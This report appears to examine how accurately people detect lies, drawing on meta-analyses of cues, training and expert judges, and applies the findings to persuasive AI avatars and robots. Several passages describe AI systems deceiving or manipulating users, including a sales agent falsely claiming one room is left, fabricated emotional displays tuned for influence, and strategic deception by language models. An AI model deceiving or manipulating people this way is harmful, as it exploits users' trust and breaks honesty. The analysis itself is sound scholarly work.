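# How well people detect deception, and what that means for persuasive embodied AI

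## The question and the terms needed to ask it

People constantly judge whether others are being honest with them, using the speaker's face, voice and words, and what they already know about the subject. Psychologists have studied these judgements for decades, mostly by playing people recordings of true and false statements and counting how often they correctly identify which are which. In nearly all of these studies, the speaker is human. AI systems now talk too, often with a face and in a few cases with a robot body, and some researchers worry that nobody can judge such a system's sincerity by watching or listening to it. Whether they are right depends largely on how well people judge one another's sincerity, and how they do it.

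### The protection argument

Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist who founded the company Unanimous AI, has pressed the worry harder than most. He grants that human salespeople already size customers up and adapt their pitch. But customers size up the salesperson in return. When a human being tries to influence you, he writes in VentureBeat's *Like it or not, AI is learning how to influence you*, "you can usually sense their motives and honesty." With an AI agent, he thinks, the reading runs one way only. Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

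1. People have some protection from manipulation, because they can read insincerity in a speaker's face, voice and manner.
2. An artificial face or voice shows whatever its makers or its software choose to show, so it gives people no insincerity to read.
3. Therefore an AI system with a face or a voice removes the protection.

Rosenberg (2026) holds both premises in *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* and calls the result "emotional asymmetry". The agent estimates the user's mood from words, tone and facial expression, while the user sees a fabricated emotion, perhaps designed for maximum effect, that corresponds to no state of the system. He adds a feedback loop: the agent tries a line, detects the reaction, adjusts and tries again. In its strongest form, the worry is that people lose a defence just as the other side learns to read them better than any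 salesperson could. He also lists asymmetries that a plain text chatbot could have, such as stored knowledge of the user and command of facts, but the emotional one depends on a face or a voice.

There is decent support for the claim about artificial faces. Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella (2026), in *When Words and Bodies Disagree*, built a virtual woman who speaks the words "I am happy for you" while her body conveys something else. They wrote or generated 18 short scenes and had a language model choose the nonverbal behaviour to go with the last line of each. When the model had only the line itself, it tended to pick behaviour that matched the words. When it also had the social situation, it picked suitable mismatches, and the people who watched the resulting animations read them as intended. One kind of mismatch in the study is leakage, the idea that hidden feelings escape involuntarily into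 the face, body or voice. In a person, leakage is involuntary by definition. Here software selected it from a description of the scene. (The purpose was benign: trainee counsellors could practise on a virtual patient who hides distress.)

By contrast, the claim that people can detect insincerity is an empirical one about human beings. Rosenberg introduces it with "after all" and offers no experiment to support it. It may well be true, but it is the kind of claim that everybody feels to be true, which is a reason to check the evidence.

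The argument also leaves open whether a video avatar is worse than a text chatbot. A text chatbot has no face to read either, so users lose nothing by moving from text to video. If the avatar's face makes things worse, it must do so by adding signals that people trust. Rosenberg believes that people will respond to an avatar's warm smile and forget that it is simulated. That claim about persuasive force needs its own evidence.

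In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) counted the lack of a body among AI's weaknesses as a persuader, because body language, speech patterns and physical mannerisms strongly influence whom people trust, and the AI systems they considered had none of these. That description was fair in March 2023 but is now out of date.

### What embodied systems can do in late 2026

An embodied AI is a system that interacts with people through a voice, an animated or photorealistic face (an avatar) or a physical robot body. An everyday example is the talking face on a hotel's check-in screen. In *The Manipulation Problem*, Rosenberg (2023) calls the software a chatbot if it uses text, a virtual agent if it adds a voice, and a virtual human if it also has a face. His term for a virtual human that speaks for a paying third party is "virtual spokesperson."

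Older voice assistants used separate programs to transcribe the user's speech, write a reply and read it aloud, and running them in sequence caused awkward pauses. Newer models are "full-duplex", meaning that they can listen and speak at the same time. One of these, NVIDIA's PersonaPlex, handles interruptions and makes listening noises such as "mm-hm". Whoever deploys it chooses its voice from a range and describes its role in a text prompt. Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue* describes voice agents that keep talking while they work on a task in the background, and that take in images as well as sound.

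AI-generated faces have improved quickly. In September 2026 Google released Live Avatar, a video persona for businesses' customer service lines. McNeal (2026), in *Google's new Gemini Live Avatars*, reports that it adapts its lip movements and facial expressions across 97 languages and can look up data during the conversation. Tavus sells a face engine that, according to Tavus' *Phoenix-4*, generates emotional reactions in real time, including micro-expressions. These are very brief facial movements that researchers who believe in leakage have long examined for signs of concealed feeling.

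The most lifelike avatars so far are probably Emma and Nora, which the Seattle startup Nuance Labs released in November 2026. *AI video chatbots are remarkably lifelike* (Fox, 2026) describes how the company worked with professional actresses and gave each persona her own small mannerisms, such as a long blink, or eyes that wander off for a moment and come back. Both react while the user is still speaking. On 1,785 questions from recordings of real conversations, the company measured an 89% overlap between the timing of its model's responses and that of human speakers; the next best system scored 35%. These figures measure only timing, not whether users believe what Emma tells them. Within two weeks of Emma's release, people had held more than a million conversations with the pair, averaging about six minutes each.

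Results from earlier in the year were more mixed. In May 2026 Mazumdar, Park and colleagues, in *VideoFDB*, tested conversational models on 237 clips from real video calls and found that they systematically missed nonverbal signals such as nods, smiles and gestures. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), whose *EchoAvatar* generates full-body movement from live audio, likewise judged that artificial voices had come close to human ones while artificial bodies still lagged in responsiveness. Emma and Nora came later and show a face on a screen, which is easier to generate than a whole body.

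Physical robots are less common, but by the end of 2025 more than 140 Chinese manufacturers had brought out over 330 humanoid models. In October 2025, 1X opened pre-orders for NEO, a humanoid for the home, with deliveries due to begin in 2026. HSToday's *Embodied AI and the Contest for Narrative Authority* describes NEO as a machine that folds laundry, fetches things, holds conversations through a built-in language model and remembers earlier ones. Its author runs a business that sells protection against psychological manipulation by AI, so he has a financial interest in raising alarm. NEO also has a mode in which a human expert guides it through chores it has not learned. The household may then be dealing partly with a person, which complicates the question of whose sincerity it is judging.

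### Deception, lying, persuasion and manipulation

A used car sale can illustrate each term. Persuasion changes a person's mind or choices. For example, a mechanic shows you three years of repair bills and convinces you to get rid of your car. Manipulation does this by bypassing or exploiting the person's judgement, often covertly. A dealer manipulates a tired couple, without saying anything false, by keeping them waiting for two hours so that they will sign anything to get home. Deception means deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief, as when a seller wipes the engine clean before every viewing so that buyers will think it does not leak. A lie does this by stating something the speaker believes is false, such as "It has never leaked a drop."

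Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, treat deception as a kind of manipulation, and manipulation as a kind of persuasion. They distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which works by open argument, but admit that the border between the two is blurry. Their example is the selective use of true facts, which makes the mechanic who leaves out the two years without a repair a borderline case.

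"On purpose" is hard to apply to machines because philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs or intentions. Jones and Bergen avoid this problem by using the term strategic deception for cases where a system can give true answers but produces misleading ones when its instructions or rewards favour them. Similarly, this report says that an AI system deceives on purpose when the behaviour serves a goal that somebody gave it or that it has learned. A chatbot that garbles a train time has made a mistake. But a booking agent instructed to close sales deceives customers if it tells each of them that one room is left when there are twelve, whether or not it has beliefs or intentions. Burtell and Woodside do not require intent for persuasion. Their example is LaMDA, a Google language model that convinced one of the company's engineers that it was sentient, though nobody at Google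 had wanted that.

Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, argue that a human face on a robot is already a deception because it "shows the false", and that a chatbot's "I think" hides the fact that it is performing a statistical calculation. They grade systems from level 0, a machine presented with no human qualities, to level 3, a machine presented as having feelings and a self. In between are a robot that looks human but keeps reminding users that it is a robot, and an exercise coach that says "I believe in you!" and leaves users to draw their own conclusions. The grading is useful, but the broad definition is less useful for the present question because it makes every avatar deceptive by definition, leaving nothing to investigate. On the narrower definition, a smiling robot deceives its owner only if the smile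 serves to give the owner a false belief.

The protection argument depends on insincerity, which means expressing a belief or feeling that one does not have. This includes lying, but also behavior such as smiling warmly at a guest one cannot stand.

### Three tasks that people confuse

To tell a lie from a truth, a listener has to judge whether the speaker believes her own statement, such as whether a seller who denies a leak knew about it. An experimenter can usually check that judgment because he knows what the speaker saw or did.

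Telling felt emotion from performed emotion means judging whether a display of emotion reflects a real feeling. A waiter who smiles at you may be pleased to see you or may be working for a tip. The right answer is harder to establish here, because an experimenter must either produce a real feeling or take the person's word for it.

Telling a machine from a person is another separate task. For example, when a voice on the telephone gives a name and says it is calling from your bank, you may wonder whether it belongs to a person or a machine.

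Someone who succeeds at one of these tasks may still fail at the others. Suppose an airline's avatar introduces itself as an AI, says with a troubled face that it is sorry about your cancelled flight, and tells you that the next free seat is on Thursday. You know it is a machine, and you may well suspect that the sorrow is a performance, but neither helps you find out whether the airline is keeping a Tuesday seat for customers who pay more. The consumer group Public Citizen points out that an AI system can deceive people who know it is not human, and Burtell and Woodside make the same point about persuasion.

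People often use evidence about one task in arguments about another. In *The End of Trust*, a computer security paper, Zafar, Nemecek and Ayday (2026) write that the cues that once marked a legitimate contact are no longer reliable, because software can now synthesise response timing, conversational nuance, voices and faces. Those cues told people who or what they were dealing with, and the attackers in the paper are impostors posing as a recruiter, a landlord or a colleague. Their claim resembles the protection argument, but recognising an impostor is a different task from recognising a lie, since a real recruiter can also lie about the salary.

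The protection argument contains a jump of this kind. It moves from people's ability to sense motives and honesty to the fact that an avatar's emotions are fabricated. Fabricated emotion defeats lie detection only if people detect lies through emotional cues, such as a flicker of guilt or a nervous voice. If they mostly do it another way, such as by checking the story against what they know, a perfect artificial face does much less to weaken their ability to detect lies.

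### How a lie-detection experiment works

Psychologists have a standard experiment for measuring how well people detect lies. They record people, called senders, who either lie or tell the truth about something, such as a film they have just watched or whether they took money from a desk. They then play short clips to judges, usually strangers to the senders, who answer "lie" or "truth" after each one. Half of the clips are lies, so a judge who guesses at random will get 50% right on average. The most quoted figure in this field, about 54%, comes from pooling such experiments. Researchers can also play only the sound or provide a transcript to learn how much the face or the voice contributes.

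In the basic version, judges cannot ask questions, look anything up or draw on past dealings with the sender. They have only the sender's words and demeanor (how the sender comes across through face, voice, posture and manner). This is unlike most of life, but it makes for a fairly direct test of whether people can tell when a stranger is insincere.

A single accuracy score hides a good deal, so researchers split it. The hit rate is the share of lies that a judge calls lies. The false-alarm rate is the share of truths that the judge wrongly calls lies. Neither means much alone: a cynic who calls everybody a liar has a perfect hit rate. The base rate is the share of messages in a setting that are lies, and it ties the other two to overall accuracy:

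accuracy = base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a judge doubts 60% of lies (her hit rate) and 30% of honest statements (her false-alarm rate). In the laboratory, where half of the statements are lies, she is right 65% of the time. In a more ordinary setting, where 50 of 1,000 statements are lies, she catches 30 lies but also doubts 285 of the 950 honest statements, so fewer than one in ten of her accusations is correct. Her overall accuracy there is 69.5%, while someone who believes every statement, and so catches no lies, is 95% accurate.

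In a laboratory study, the experimenter sets the base rate of deception. For an AI sales agent, the company that deploys it largely determines that rate, and could change the agent's instructions so that it went from deceiving in almost no conversations to deceiving in almost all of them overnight, while its face and voice stayed the same.

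## How accurately people tell lies from truths

Like Rosenberg, American courts assume that people can sense honesty. They exclude lie-detecting devices and deception experts, and tell jurors to consider a witness's demeanor when deciding whether the witness is truthful. One legal scholar, quoted in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), wrote that "lie detecting is what our juries do best." Psychologists have tested this ability in experiments since at least 1941, and the results are much less favorable.

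### The 54% figure

In a meta-analysis, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo statistically pooled the results of earlier studies from 206 documents, 73 of them unpublished. In these studies, 24,483 judges assessed statements by 4,435 senders. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judges had special training, a polygraph or any earlier acquaintance with the sender. In a typical study, about 41 judges each saw 16 people make one statement apiece, and the statements lasted a little under a minute.

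On average, the judges were right 54% of the time. They correctly classified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe people and called about 56% of all statements honest.

Average accuracy stays close to 54% across studies. Among the 292 groups of judges who gave simple "lie" or "truth" answers, the best group averaged 73% and the worst 31%, but half of the groups fell between 50% and 58%. The extreme results came from small studies, where chance has a larger effect on the average. In the largest study, which had 10,304 judgments, accuracy was 54.3%. After adjusting for chance differences in which judges took part, Bond and DePaulo estimated that true accuracy varied between studies with a standard deviation of only 4.5 percentage points.

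Judges were right 56% of the time when they called a statement a lie and 54% of the time when they called one true. These figures come from experiments in which half of the statements are lies, a feature that *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) examines in a reanalysis of the same data. As the last section's arithmetic showed, accusations are wrong far more often when lies are rare.

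### Separating ability from trust

Since suspicion alone can produce a good hit rate, researchers need a measure that ignores how suspicious a judge is. Sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d prime"), does this. Suppose that every statement strikes a judge as more or less honest, and that she says "lie" whenever the impression falls below some cutoff. True statements will make a slightly better impression on average than lies, but with a lot of overlap. d′ is the distance between the two averages, in units of the standard deviation of her impressions from one statement to the next. The formula is:

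d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. Half of the curve lies below its middle, so z(0.50) is 0, and smaller proportions give negative numbers. Bond and DePaulo's judges called 47% of lies lies, so their hit rate was 0.47. They doubted the 39% of truths that they failed to classify correctly, so their false-alarm rate was 0.39. That gives:

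d′ = z(0.47) − z(0.39) = −0.08 − (−0.28) = 0.20

The usual measure of the judge's leaning, c, is minus the average of the two z values, which here is 0.18. A judge with no leaning would score 0, and a positive score means that she says "lie" less readily than such a judge would. If she dropped her leaning but kept her d′ of 0.20, she would still get only 54% right. With the same d′, if she heard one lie and one truth picked at random, the truth would seem more honest to her about 56% of the time.

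Bond and DePaulo's own average d′ is 0.24, which is also close to zero. They calculated d′ separately for each of 207 groups and then took the mean. The calculation above gives a slightly lower result because it starts from rounded averages and mixes groups that were more and less suspicious.

Their abstract gives a different number, a d of about 0.40, and describes it as larger than about 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. This d is the gap between how often judges believe truths (61%) and how often they believe lies (53%), which is 8 percentage points, divided by how much judges differ from one another in those percentages. Because it is measured differently from the result of the calculation above, the larger number does not mean that people are twice as good at telling lies from truths as that calculation suggests.

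That makes d depend on the length of the test. If judges of identical ability each hear eight truths and eight lies, luck alone will spread their percentages with a standard deviation of about 17.5 points, and d will be 8 divided by 17.5, or 0.46. If they each hear 32 truths and 32 lies instead, luck evens out, the spread halves, and d doubles to 0.91, although nobody has become better at spotting lies. In both cases d′ is 0.20. Bond and DePaulo acknowledge that the ability looks poor as a percentage and respectable when scaled by differences between judges. The d′ of 0.20 is the relevant number for how much someone can learn from watching one salesman make one claim.

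### What the face contributes

Fifty of the studies in the meta-analysis directly test how much the face and the voice help, because the experimenters varied what the judges received. Judges who had only silent video did clearly worse than judges who could hear the sender. They even did worse than judges who read a transcript and so had no demeanor to go on at all. Across the whole literature, Bond and DePaulo's averages were:

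| What the judges received | Statements they called honest | Judgments they got right |
|---|---|---|
| Silent video | 52.2% | 50.5% |
| Sound only | 58.8% | 53.0% |
| Video with sound | 56.3% | 54.0% |

With silent video, people did half a percentage point better than chance. Judges who saw only the face could not tell lies from truths (d = 0.01), and judges who saw only the body did no better. The body result does not fit the old theory that liars control their faces but reveal their lies through their hands and feet, though only nine groups of judges saw the body alone.

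Adding pictures to sound did not significantly change accuracy in the controlled comparisons. Replacing the recording with a transcript did not either, though only a few experiments tested transcripts.

A recent experiment supports this. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So!*, recorded 14 people who each described one bad experience they had really had, such as an accident or a loss, and one they had made up. Then 246 participants judged eight of these accounts as video with sound, as sound only or as a transcript. The three groups did not differ significantly, although the researchers had predicted in a advance registration that the video group would do worst because faces would distract people from the words. Participants recognised 59% of the truths and 38% of the lies, an average of just under 49%. On a credibility scale from 1 to 10, they gave the truths 5.95 and the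 lies 6.05.

This weakens the protection argument. If seeing a human face barely helps people detect lies, they lose very little when an unreadable artificial face replaces it. The voice may help more, but judges given a transcript do about as well as judges given a recording, so people's small ability to detect lies seems to depend mostly on the words. People can examine an avatar's words as closely as anyone else's. Whether a face designed to win trust makes an avatar more persuasive is a separate question.

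### Professionals and "wizards"

An average of 54% could hide a few people who detect lies very well. The obvious candidates are people who deal with liars for a living, and Bond and DePaulo found 2,842 of them in the literature, including police officers, judges, psychiatrists, job interviewers and auditors. In 19 studies where professionals and other people judged the same statements, the professionals did very slightly worse, by an amount well within chance. Across all studies, professionals got 54.5% right and other people got 53.3%, but the gap disappeared after adjusting statistically for differences between the studies. Professionals do seem to be more suspicious, calling 52% of statements honest compared with 56% for other people.

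Children's lies are no easier to detect than adults' lies. Palo Alto University's *(In)Accuracy of Adults' Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance* summarises a 2017 meta-analysis in which adults, including professionals, generally did no better than chance.

In a second meta-analysis in 2008, Bond and DePaulo used data from 247 groups of judges to examine whether some people detect lies better than others. Scores on a short test vary a good deal through luck, so they devised a way to estimate how much judges would differ on an endless test, and found that they would hardly differ at all. Science News' *Lie defectives*, which reported the work at the time, gives the best individual score as about 75% and explains that guessing alone could have produced a top score that high.

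Luck alone can make some people look like skilled lie detectors. If 1,000 people, each with a true accuracy of 54%, judge 16 clips, about 23 of them will get at least 13 right, a score above 80%. If a researcher interviewed those 23 about their methods, their answers wouldn't explain their high scores, because their true accuracy is the same as everyone else's.

Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman, the best-known defenders of the idea that some people are exceptional lie detectors, respond that the talent should be rare and specialised, with some psychotherapists quickly spotting lies about feelings and some police officers quickly spotting lies about crimes. O'Sullivan told Science News that clear differences in ability show up when researchers test the right people. The people she and Ekman called wizards had to score at least 80% on two out of three tests, which is harder to do by luck,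 but if each test had ten clips, about 22 in every 1,000 ordinary judges would still manage it. Defenders of the wizards reply that thousands of college students have taken such tests and none has qualified. That is a fair point, since dozens of those students should have qualified by luck if they all took all three tests.

Gary Bond's *Deception Detection Expertise* (2008) offers some of the better evidence for O'Sullivan's side. Bond (not the psychologist Charles Bond) filmed paroled felons making true and false statements and showed the films to students and law enforcement staff. He assessed promising judges twice, a sound precaution because a lucky score rarely repeats. He identified two experts, both correctional officers at the Bureau of Indian Affairs, who had scored above 80% in the first assessment.

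O'Sullivan and two other critics, Pigott and Wu, published objections to the 2008 meta-analysis, and Bond and DePaulo (2008) answered them in *Individual Differences in Judging Deception*. A handful of experts could exist without disturbing the averages, but the skill of two correctional officers doesn't protect the general public from a persuasive avatar, and the premise at issue is about what people in general can do. Later work supports Bond and DePaulo on that question. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* describes a large replication in which trusting people were neither better nor worse than wary ones at telling lies from truths, but believed more of what they heard, true or false.

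### Confidence and training

People don't realize how bad they are at spotting lies. In a 2023 study that BBC Science Focus describes in *The only real way to catch a liar, according to psychologists*, 75% of 500 participants said they were good at it.

People who feel sure of their judgments about who is lying are hardly more accurate than people who feel unsure. *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception* (DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues, 1997) pooled 18 samples and found a correlation of 0.04 between judges' confidence and their accuracy, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Confidence therefore accounted for less than a fifth of one percent of the differences in accuracy. It was associated with believing people, whether or not they were telling the truth, and judges who were closer to the sender also felt more confident. A customer's conviction that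 a salesman was honest with her is therefore very weak evidence that he was, and the same presumably goes for a customer who talked to an avatar.

Training improves people's accuracy slightly. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) pooled 30 experiments that compared trained judges with untrained ones. The trained judges did better by 0.33 standard deviations. With about 20 statements per study on average, chance alone would give scores a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so the gain is roughly four points, say from 54% to 58%. The unpublished studies showed a smaller benefit than the published ones (0.20 against 0.37), which suggests that the average somewhat overstates the benefit of training.

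The benefit of training depended heavily on what the course taught. Teaching people to look for nonverbal and vocal signs had a small effect, and so did telling them after each judgment whether they had been right. The largest gains, about 0.65 standard deviations, came from teaching people to examine the content of a statement, such as how detailed and consistent it is. Several of those courses also differed from the rest by teaching signs of truth instead of signs of lying, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit came from the focus on content. Overall, training improved people's accuracy on lies but barely changed their accuracy on truths.

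Courses in reading faces are popular but have a poor record. In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues tested a program that teaches people to recognise very brief facial movements. They randomly assigned 90 people to the program, a bogus course or no training, and each person then judged five videos. Those who took the real course did no better than the others. With about 150 judgments per group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but it would have detected one large enough to justify paying for the training.

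The meta-analysis *Why do lie-catchers fail?* found that people detect lies poorly because liars and truth-tellers behave too much alike to give judges many useful cues. The next section explains this in more detail.

### Are laboratory lies too artificial?

Lies that matter, told to people who know the liar, may be much easier to spot than the lies in these experiments. A student who pretends to have liked a film has nothing to lose, has the experimenter's permission to lie, and is talking to strangers who cannot ask her anything. Bond and DePaulo describe a common reaction among researchers, who dislike the finding, blame some feature of the method, fix it, run a new study and announce that this one is valid. Accuracy in the new studies is sometimes higher than average, but it has never been high enough to be of much practical use. Their description is slightly unkind, since science normally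 works this way, so the individual objections are worth examining.

Liars with a lot to lose seem to be only slightly easier to catch, if at all, though they might be more nervous. In twenty studies that varied how badly senders wanted to be believed, judges told lies from truths slightly better when senders cared more (d = 0.17). But a comparison across the whole literature found almost no difference, with judges right 53.4% of the time for unmotivated senders and 53.9% for motivated ones.

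The clearer effect of motivation was to make people look dishonest, whether or not they were lying. In silent video, judges believed 54% of statements by senders who had no special reason to care about being believed, but only 47% of statements by senders who did. Motivation did not change how honest senders sounded. A jury that judges an honest but frightened defendant by her demeanor may therefore wrongly disbelieve her. An avatar does not get nervous, so it avoids this problem unless its designers make it look nervous.

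O'Sullivan thinks that some judges would do better with certain kinds of lies. She told Science News of a study, then awaiting publication, in which experienced police officers identified high-stakes lies by real suspects far more often than low-stakes lies by students. The officers may have been better at detecting the suspects' lies, or they may simply trust suspects less than students. To choose between these explanations, one needs to know how often they disbelieved honest suspects. Bond and DePaulo's 2008 analysis, which included crime suspects among the people being judged, found no advantage for highly motivated liars.

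Still, the complaint is partly justified, because "motivated" senders in most of these experiments faced nothing as serious as prison. Hauch and colleagues sorted their training studies by motivation, counting payments of $1 to $50 as low to medium, and found only four in which the senders had strong reasons to be believed. Bond and DePaulo report that accuracy also stays within a few points of 50% for high-stakes lies, but there are far fewer studies of such lies, including those told by murderers and in criminal interrogations, than studies of students.

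**Permission.** Senders in experiments usually lie because somebody told them to, so they have no reason to feel guilty, and guilt is one of the feelings that are supposed to give liars away. Bond and DePaulo also report accuracy close to 50% in studies of lies that nobody had authorised. They doubt that guilt is as common as the objection assumes. Most everyday lies are small and easy to excuse, and they think the liar's torment is mainly imagined by people judging somebody else's lies.

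They do accept a related criticism, which is that experimenters make everyone lie, including people who hardly ever would. Outside the laboratory, some people lie much more than others, and the standard experiment leaves out the useful information about who they are.

Judges are slightly more accurate when they have seen the sender before. In experiments that compared the two conditions, judges got 56% right with prior exposure and 52% without it. But familiarity also made people more trusting. Bond and DePaulo again describe accuracy within a few points of 50% for long-term acquaintances, including lovers. Together with the finding that closeness raises confidence, this suggests that intimacy mostly makes people more certain that they would recognize a lie.

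Most judges in this research watch recordings, whereas a customer in a showroom can interrupt the salesman, push back and watch his reaction. In experiments, people talking to the speaker and people only looking on did not differ significantly in accuracy. Across the literature, however, people judged 65% of statements honest when they were in the conversation, and about 56% when they watched the speaker talk to someone else. The new avatars offer real-time conversation, which with human speakers seems to make people more likely to believe what they hear, but no more accurate.

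Timothy Levine, a deception researcher whose work Jarrett (2014) describes in *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic*, makes a better version of this objection. He accepts that passive viewers do badly, but argues that they are waiting for liars to give themselves away, while a competent interrogator asks strategic questions that draw the truth out. The studies of live interaction do not settle his objection, because people can take part in a conversation without questioning the other person well.

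Bond and DePaulo also concede that their judges had to decide on the spot, usually without knowing what the sender stood to gain. People asked how they discovered a lie in their own lives rarely mention how the liar behaved at the time. They talk about physical evidence or something a third person told them, often days or months later. If people usually catch liars this way, the experiments are a poor guide to how often lies are discovered. They are still a good guide to what people can tell from a stranger's face and manner, which is the ability the protection argument depends on.

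## What a liar's behaviour shows, and why some people are believed regardless

People may be bad at spotting lies because they look for the wrong signs, which they could learn to correct, or because liars give very few signs, in which case watching more carefully would hardly help. The difference matters for the protection argument because an avatar can only deprive people of signs that human liars actually give.

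### Why lying ought to show

A cue is any observable feature of speech or behaviour that differs, or that people think differs, between lies and truths. According to Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, most theories of such cues hold that lying puts a person into a different state of mind from telling the truth, and that this changes how the person behaves. If so, an observer can detect the lie from the behaviour, though not every time. The theories disagree about which state of mind is responsible.

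Charles Darwin thought that people would struggle to hold back strong feelings, and Ekman applied the idea to lying. According to this leakage theory, liars may be afraid of getting caught, guilty about the lie or delighted that it is working, and any of these feelings may show in their behaviour. *Unobtrusive deception detection* gives the examples of nervous people tapping their feet or touching their faces to relieve tension. Other researchers emphasise bodily arousal, which could raise the pitch of the voice and widen the pupils.

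Aldert Vrij, a psychologist at the University of Portsmouth, puts more weight on mental effort. A man who invents a weekend in Lisbon has to make up a hotel, remember what he has said about it and avoid anything his wife could check, while a man who went there only has to remember the trip. The liar should therefore give fewer details and contradict himself more often. In interpersonal deception theory, David Buller and Judee Burgoon add that liars try to control their behaviour because they know people are watching them, and may come across as stiff or rehearsed as a result.

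These theories sometimes predict opposite behaviour. A frightened liar should fidget more, but a liar who is concentrating hard or controlling his movements should fidget less. DePaulo doubts that lying and telling the truth feel very different. Honest people also want others to believe them, so an honest job applicant rehearses her answers and watches her posture.

Levine complains that the theories let their supporters explain away contrary evidence. Ekman, for example, expects leakage when the stakes are high, so if an experiment finds none, his supporters can reply that the stakes were too low. This reply can be tested. In *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, Hartwig and Bond (2014) gathered 144 samples of liars and truth-tellers, who produced 26,866 messages. Lies were no easier to detect from the senders' measured behaviour when the senders had stronger reasons to be believed.

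### What liars actually do

In *Cues to Deception* (2003), DePaulo and colleagues pooled 120 samples of liars and truth-tellers to examine 158 possible behavioural cues to lying. Bogaard and colleagues note that nearly 75% of these cues were unrelated to lying. Most of the rest were only weakly related.

The table below shows some of the cues that researchers had studied at least ten times, using the 2003 averages that Levine lists. d is the average difference between lies and truths on a cue, in standard deviations of that cue. A positive number means liars show more of it. The last column gives the accuracy a judge would have if they measured only that cue, measured it perfectly and chose the best cutoff, assuming that half of the statements were lies and that the cue followed a bell curve of the same width for lies and truths.

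| Cue | Studies | d | Best accuracy from this cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of details | 24 | −0.30 | 56% |
| Vocal tension | 10 | 0.26 | 55% |
| Vocal pitch | 21 | 0.21 | 54% |
| Fidgeting | 14 | 0.16 | 53% |
| Eye contact | 32 | 0.01 | 50% |
| Smiling | 27 | 0.00 | 50% |

Judges would be no less accurate if they ignored a speaker's gaze. If they counted every detail in the speaker's account without error, they would do about two percentage points better than ordinary people who watch and guess. Wider pupils were a somewhat better sign of lying (d = 0.39), but few people can measure a speaker's pupils during a conversation.

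Even these modest figures may be too high. In *Lessons From Pinocchio*, the psychologist Timothy Luke used simulations to examine what happens when researchers run small studies and journals prefer positive results. If a study compares 20 liars with 20 truth-tellers, the groups have to differ by about 0.64 standard deviations for the result to be statistically significant. If journals published only significant results, every published effect from such studies would be at least that large, even for a cue that had nothing to do with lying. Luke concludes that nobody can tell from the existing literature whether any particular cue is real or a false positive. His conclusion applies to the cues in the table as well.

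The estimated effects of some cues have shrunk over time, which fits his argument. A 1981 meta-analysis put the effect for vocal pitch at 2.26, which would have made pitch an excellent lie detector. The 2003 figure was 0.21, and a later, smaller analysis found 0.18. The estimate for pupil dilation fell from 1.49 to 0.39. Levine also found that the most studied cues tend to have the smallest effects.

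Individual experiments nevertheless keep finding cues to deception. When Hartwig and Bond combined all the cues measured in each study, they could statistically separate lies from truths with nearly 70% accuracy. Levine thinks much of this accuracy comes from overfitting. If a researcher measures ten behaviours in 100 statements, a few will differ between lies and truths by chance, and a formula fitted to those statements will rely on these chance differences. It will then be less accurate on the next 100. Few researchers in this field test their formulas on new statements.

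Cues also seem to depend on the person and the occasion. In 2005, Levine and his colleagues trained some judges to look for four cues to lying that earlier research supported, and trained others to look for four useless ones. The judges trained on the supported cues did worst, below even those with no training. When the researchers measured the behaviour in the recordings, they found that the speakers showed three of the four supported cues more when they were honest. There were only two speakers, so the result is weak evidence about liars in general, but it shows how a rule that holds on average can mislead someone judging one person. Learning that person's habits would not be easy either, since the speakers' behaviour also varied from one honest statement to the next.

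Fleeting micro-expressions are probably the most famous cue to deception. In *Reading Between the Lies* (2008), Stephen Porter and Leanne ten Brinke asked people to respond to happy, sad, frightening and disgusting pictures with either genuine or false expressions, then searched the recordings frame by frame. Micro-expressions appeared in 2% of the 697 expressions, and never across the whole face. Every participant showed an inconsistent emotion for longer at least once, so leakage does exist, but untrained observers could barely tell the false expressions from the genuine ones.

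Even when someone notices a micro-expression, it is poor evidence of a lie. An innocent suspect may hide her fear of the police, and a salesman may hide his dislike of a customer while telling him the truth about the car. This helps explain why the micro-expression course that Jordan and colleagues tested did not improve people's accuracy.

### Are people looking for the wrong things?

When a survey asked people in 58 countries how they spot liars, the most common answer in 51 of them was that liars look away. Eye contact has almost no connection with lying, but *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, by Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond, found that this mistaken belief explains little of people's poor performance at detecting lies.

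They used the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised to study how people judge something they cannot observe directly. People infer a lie from cues, much as a doctor infers an unseen tumour from symptoms. For each cue, the model uses two correlations. The first, between the cue and the truth, shows how well the cue indicates whether someone is lying. The second, between the cue and people's judgments, shows how closely those judgments follow the cue.

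Take the number of details. Its correlation with lying is −0.20, because liars give fewer details, and its correlation with judgments of lying is −0.37, because people suspect speakers who give few. (The −0.20 comes from a fresh pooling of DePaulo's data, and implies a somewhat stronger link than the d in the table above.) People are therefore right to use this cue, but they trust it more than it deserves. Here are some others, where a positive number means that more of the cue goes with lying, or with being judged a liar:

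| Cue | Correlation with lying | Correlation with being judged a liar |
|---|---|---|
| Number of details | −0.20 | −0.37 |
| Seeming ambivalent | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Plausibility | −0.11 | −0.47 |
| Seeming nervous | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Eye contact | 0.00 | −0.15 |
| Seeming competent | −0.02 | −0.59 |

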